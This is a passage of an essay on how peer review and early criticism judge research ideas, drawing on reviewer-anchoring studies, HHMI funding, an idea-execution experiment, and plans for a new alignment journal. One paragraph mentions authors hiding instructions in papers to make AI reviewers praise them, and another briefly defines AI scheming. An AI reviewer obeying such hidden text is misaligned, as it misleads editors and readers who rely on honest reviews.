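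In the second competition, reviewers also explained their revisions. Those who had seen lower scores looked for further faults. Those who had seen similar or higher scores wrote more about their confidence in their first judgement and less about the proposal. Lane and colleagues suggest several reasons. Scientists tend to associate criticism with expertise, so a reviewer may take a low score as a sign that somebody else knows more. Reviewers may also worry about seeming too lenient, even though they were anonymous in these competitions.

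They also suggest that timing matters. A finished paper already shows what the research achieved, so the reviewer's job is to look for mistakes, but nobody yet knows the strengths or weaknesses of research that has only been proposed. A reviewer who judges a proposal like a finished paper will count the problems, which are easy to imagine, and miss benefits that would appear only as the work went on.

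The experiment can't show that reviewers were wrong to change their judgements, because the harsher colleague may have found a real flaw. Someone about to rely on a safety plan should want reviewers who look again when a colleague is worried. For a rough idea, it would be safer to have readers write down their opinions before seeing anyone else's. But on forums, anyone who opens a post can see its score and the first critical comments before deciding what to think.

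### Funding that tolerates early failure

Protecting an idea from early judgement costs money, because somebody has to support the researcher while the idea is still failing. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) examines whether that money is well spent by studying biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American charity. HHMI chooses people instead of projects, supports them for five years at a time, is fairly lenient at the first review, and gives those it drops time to find other funding. NIH grants are shorter, tied to a plan the researcher sets out beforehand, and harder to renew after a failure.

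HHMI picks outstanding scientists, who would probably do well on any grant. Azoulay and colleagues therefore compared them with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes for young researchers. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI's choices in traits such as field, career stage and earlier publications, to approximate a group that HHMI could plausibly have chosen but didn't.

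The HHMI scientists went on to publish about 40% more papers than this group, and nearly twice as many in the most cited 1%. They also published about a third more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. One would expect both increases if patient funding encourages people to take risks, whereas merely selecting better scientists should have reduced the number of failures.

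Matching of this kind can only account for what is on record. HHMI's judges may have seen promise in an interview or a research plan that a list of publications doesn't show, and that promise could explain some of the difference. HHMI also gives its scientists more money, prestige and freedom to change direction, so patience may be only part of the reason. The scientists already had excellent track records, so the result supports giving a proven alignment researcher several years to work on an idea that critics dislike. It is much weaker evidence about newcomers such as the participants in Refine, who had three months.

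### Judging ideas before anyone tries them

Most of these records lack results for rejected ideas, because usually nobody carries those ideas out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, addressed this problem on a small scale. They paid 43 researchers to carry out one idea each, using ideas for research on language models that experts had already scored in an earlier study. People had written some of the ideas, and an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced the others.

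The ideas were assigned at random within each researcher's preferred topics, so nobody could choose the promising ones. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their projects and wrote a short paper about the results. Then 58 expert reviewers, who didn't know whether an idea had come from a person or an AI system, scored the finished work on the same scales as before.

| | Average score before, out of 10 | Average score after, out of 10 | Correlation between the two |
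|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 0.16 |
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 0.02 |
| AI ideas, overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −0.09 |
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 0.17 |

The main result Si and colleagues present is that the AI ideas looked significantly better than the human ideas on paper but lost that lead once somebody tried them. The last column, which matters more for the question of early criticism, shows that experts predicted the average effectiveness of the human ideas almost perfectly but had practically no idea which ones would turn out well. A funder who had backed the better-scored half would have done about as well by choosing at random.

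With only 19 human ideas, the true correlation for their overall scores could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. Reviewers also disagree with one another, which lowers any correlation between two sets of scores. The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that these experts could pick out the best ideas with much accuracy, but it doesn't show that early judgement is worthless.

The reviewers' written comments help explain why. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed a method would work and asked how interesting that would be. One wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict" and that everything depended on the experiments. Afterwards, nearly all reviewers discussed the results. They also noticed missing comparisons, high costs and unsuitable measurements that the first reviewers had seldom mentioned. Some of these problems had been visible from the start. For example,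 one AI idea called for ethical dilemmas from a dataset that did not exist.

The first reviewers mostly erred by being too generous, especially to the AI ideas, as defenders of harsh criticism would expect. A tougher reader might have caught the impractical plans. But being tougher on every proposal would only have lowered every score. With correlations this small, it would have removed good and bad ideas in nearly equal numbers. By the earlier formula, an objection then hardly changes the chance that a proposal is workable.

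Si and colleagues also didn't let the researchers change the central method, because they wanted to test the original ideas, but they allowed changes to details such as the datasets and models. Researchers would normally repair a method that ran into trouble, and some of the disappointing ideas might have recovered that way. The experiment therefore probably understates what early ideas can become.

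All 43 ideas were for new ways of prompting a language model, and only six were about safety. Argument alone can rarely settle whether a prompt works, so it needs an experiment. The study gives good reason to distrust a critic who says that a testable idea sounds unpromising, but much less reason to distrust one who describes a specific way for a theoretical plan to fail.

The 43 projects took about 4,400 hours in total, or a little over two years of full-time work by one person. A funder could therefore afford to develop a sample of rejected alignment proposals, at least those that researchers can test on current models.

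### Reviewing in alignment

Alignment has no comparable records, partly because much of its work never goes through formal review. Transformer quotes David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, on the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him in 2023 for not publishing in established venues. They said the people they wanted to reach were already working with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy.

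Critics quoted in the same article think this hurts the field. Some specialists in language processing complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of models "reinvent" existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream research. Another group of researchers compared work on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts 50 years ago to teach language to apes. They worried that a small set of like-minded authors would read too much into ambiguous behaviour, as the ape researchers had.

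These complaints are about false acceptance in a field known for harsh criticism. A harsh field can still make this error, because people rarely attack an assumption they share. Outside reviewers could catch such errors. Judging by the medical school's experiment, they might also give higher scores than insiders would, though they would probably miss flaws that only a specialist can see.

Insularity may also make false rejections more permanent. The papers that the medical journals turned away could go to dozens of other journals with different editors, but an alignment researcher has fewer places to try. According to Transformer, its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million to groups working on the transition to advanced AI since January 2024. If a few grantmakers who know each other all doubt an idea, its author may have no other funder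 to turn to, even though another committee might have liked it.

Sending everything to machine learning conferences wouldn't solve this. Reviewing there is compulsory, difficult and unpaid, and Transformer reports that many overworked academics hand the job to ChatGPT. ICML, a major conference, has condemned the practice and forbidden authors to hide instructions in their papers telling AI reviewers to praise the work.

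#### The alignment journal

To get better attention from reviewers, the founders of the new alignment journal plan to pay them and credit them by name. They also want software to do some routine jobs, such as finding suitable reviewers, checking reviews against the paper, and asking authors to address likely objections before a reviewer raises them. In early 2026, they expected to take their first submissions in April at the earliest, and hoped eventually to publish papers about a month after submission.

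Paid reviewers may read more carefully, but the effect of crediting reviewers by name is harder to predict. It could make them more considerate, or harsher if Lane and colleagues are right that experts fear looking lenient. The journal could test this by naming the reviewers of randomly chosen papers and comparing their reviews with those of unnamed reviewers.

Under the plan, reviewers would write an abstract to accompany each accepted paper, explaining who should read it, what it contributes and what to be careful about. This is more useful than a verdict alone because it can separate the valuable part of a paper from its flaws, as Shimi wanted critics to do. The plan doesn't mention abstracts for rejected papers, but a rejected author, who must decide whether to give up, would have more use for a statement of which part is worth keeping.

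The journal will probably not be the place for rough ideas. Its founders want to begin with theoretical work that deserves closer examination than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a machine learning conference. When a commenter asked whether it would take very speculative philosophy, the reply was that early on, "even a slight perception of softness could hurt us." This caution is understandable because new journals have to earn a reputation, but it leaves the least developed proposals on the forums.

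The founders have promised to publish turnaround times, reviewer load and author satisfaction, none of which measures how well reviewers choose papers. To measure that, the journal would have to record each reviewer's score before any discussion, follow rejected papers for several years, and ask independent experts how those papers turned out. Because the field is small, the journal could do this for every submission and judge each paper by whether its argument held up, not by citations alone.

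Even complete records would leave out papers that nobody submitted. *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* presents a mathematical model in which authors decide whether to submit by predicting how the journal will treat their papers. If a journal becomes known for rejecting a certain kind of work, fewer people submit it, and the editors may conclude that little of it exists. To detect this, the alignment journal could ask researchers each year which papers they decided not to submit, and why.
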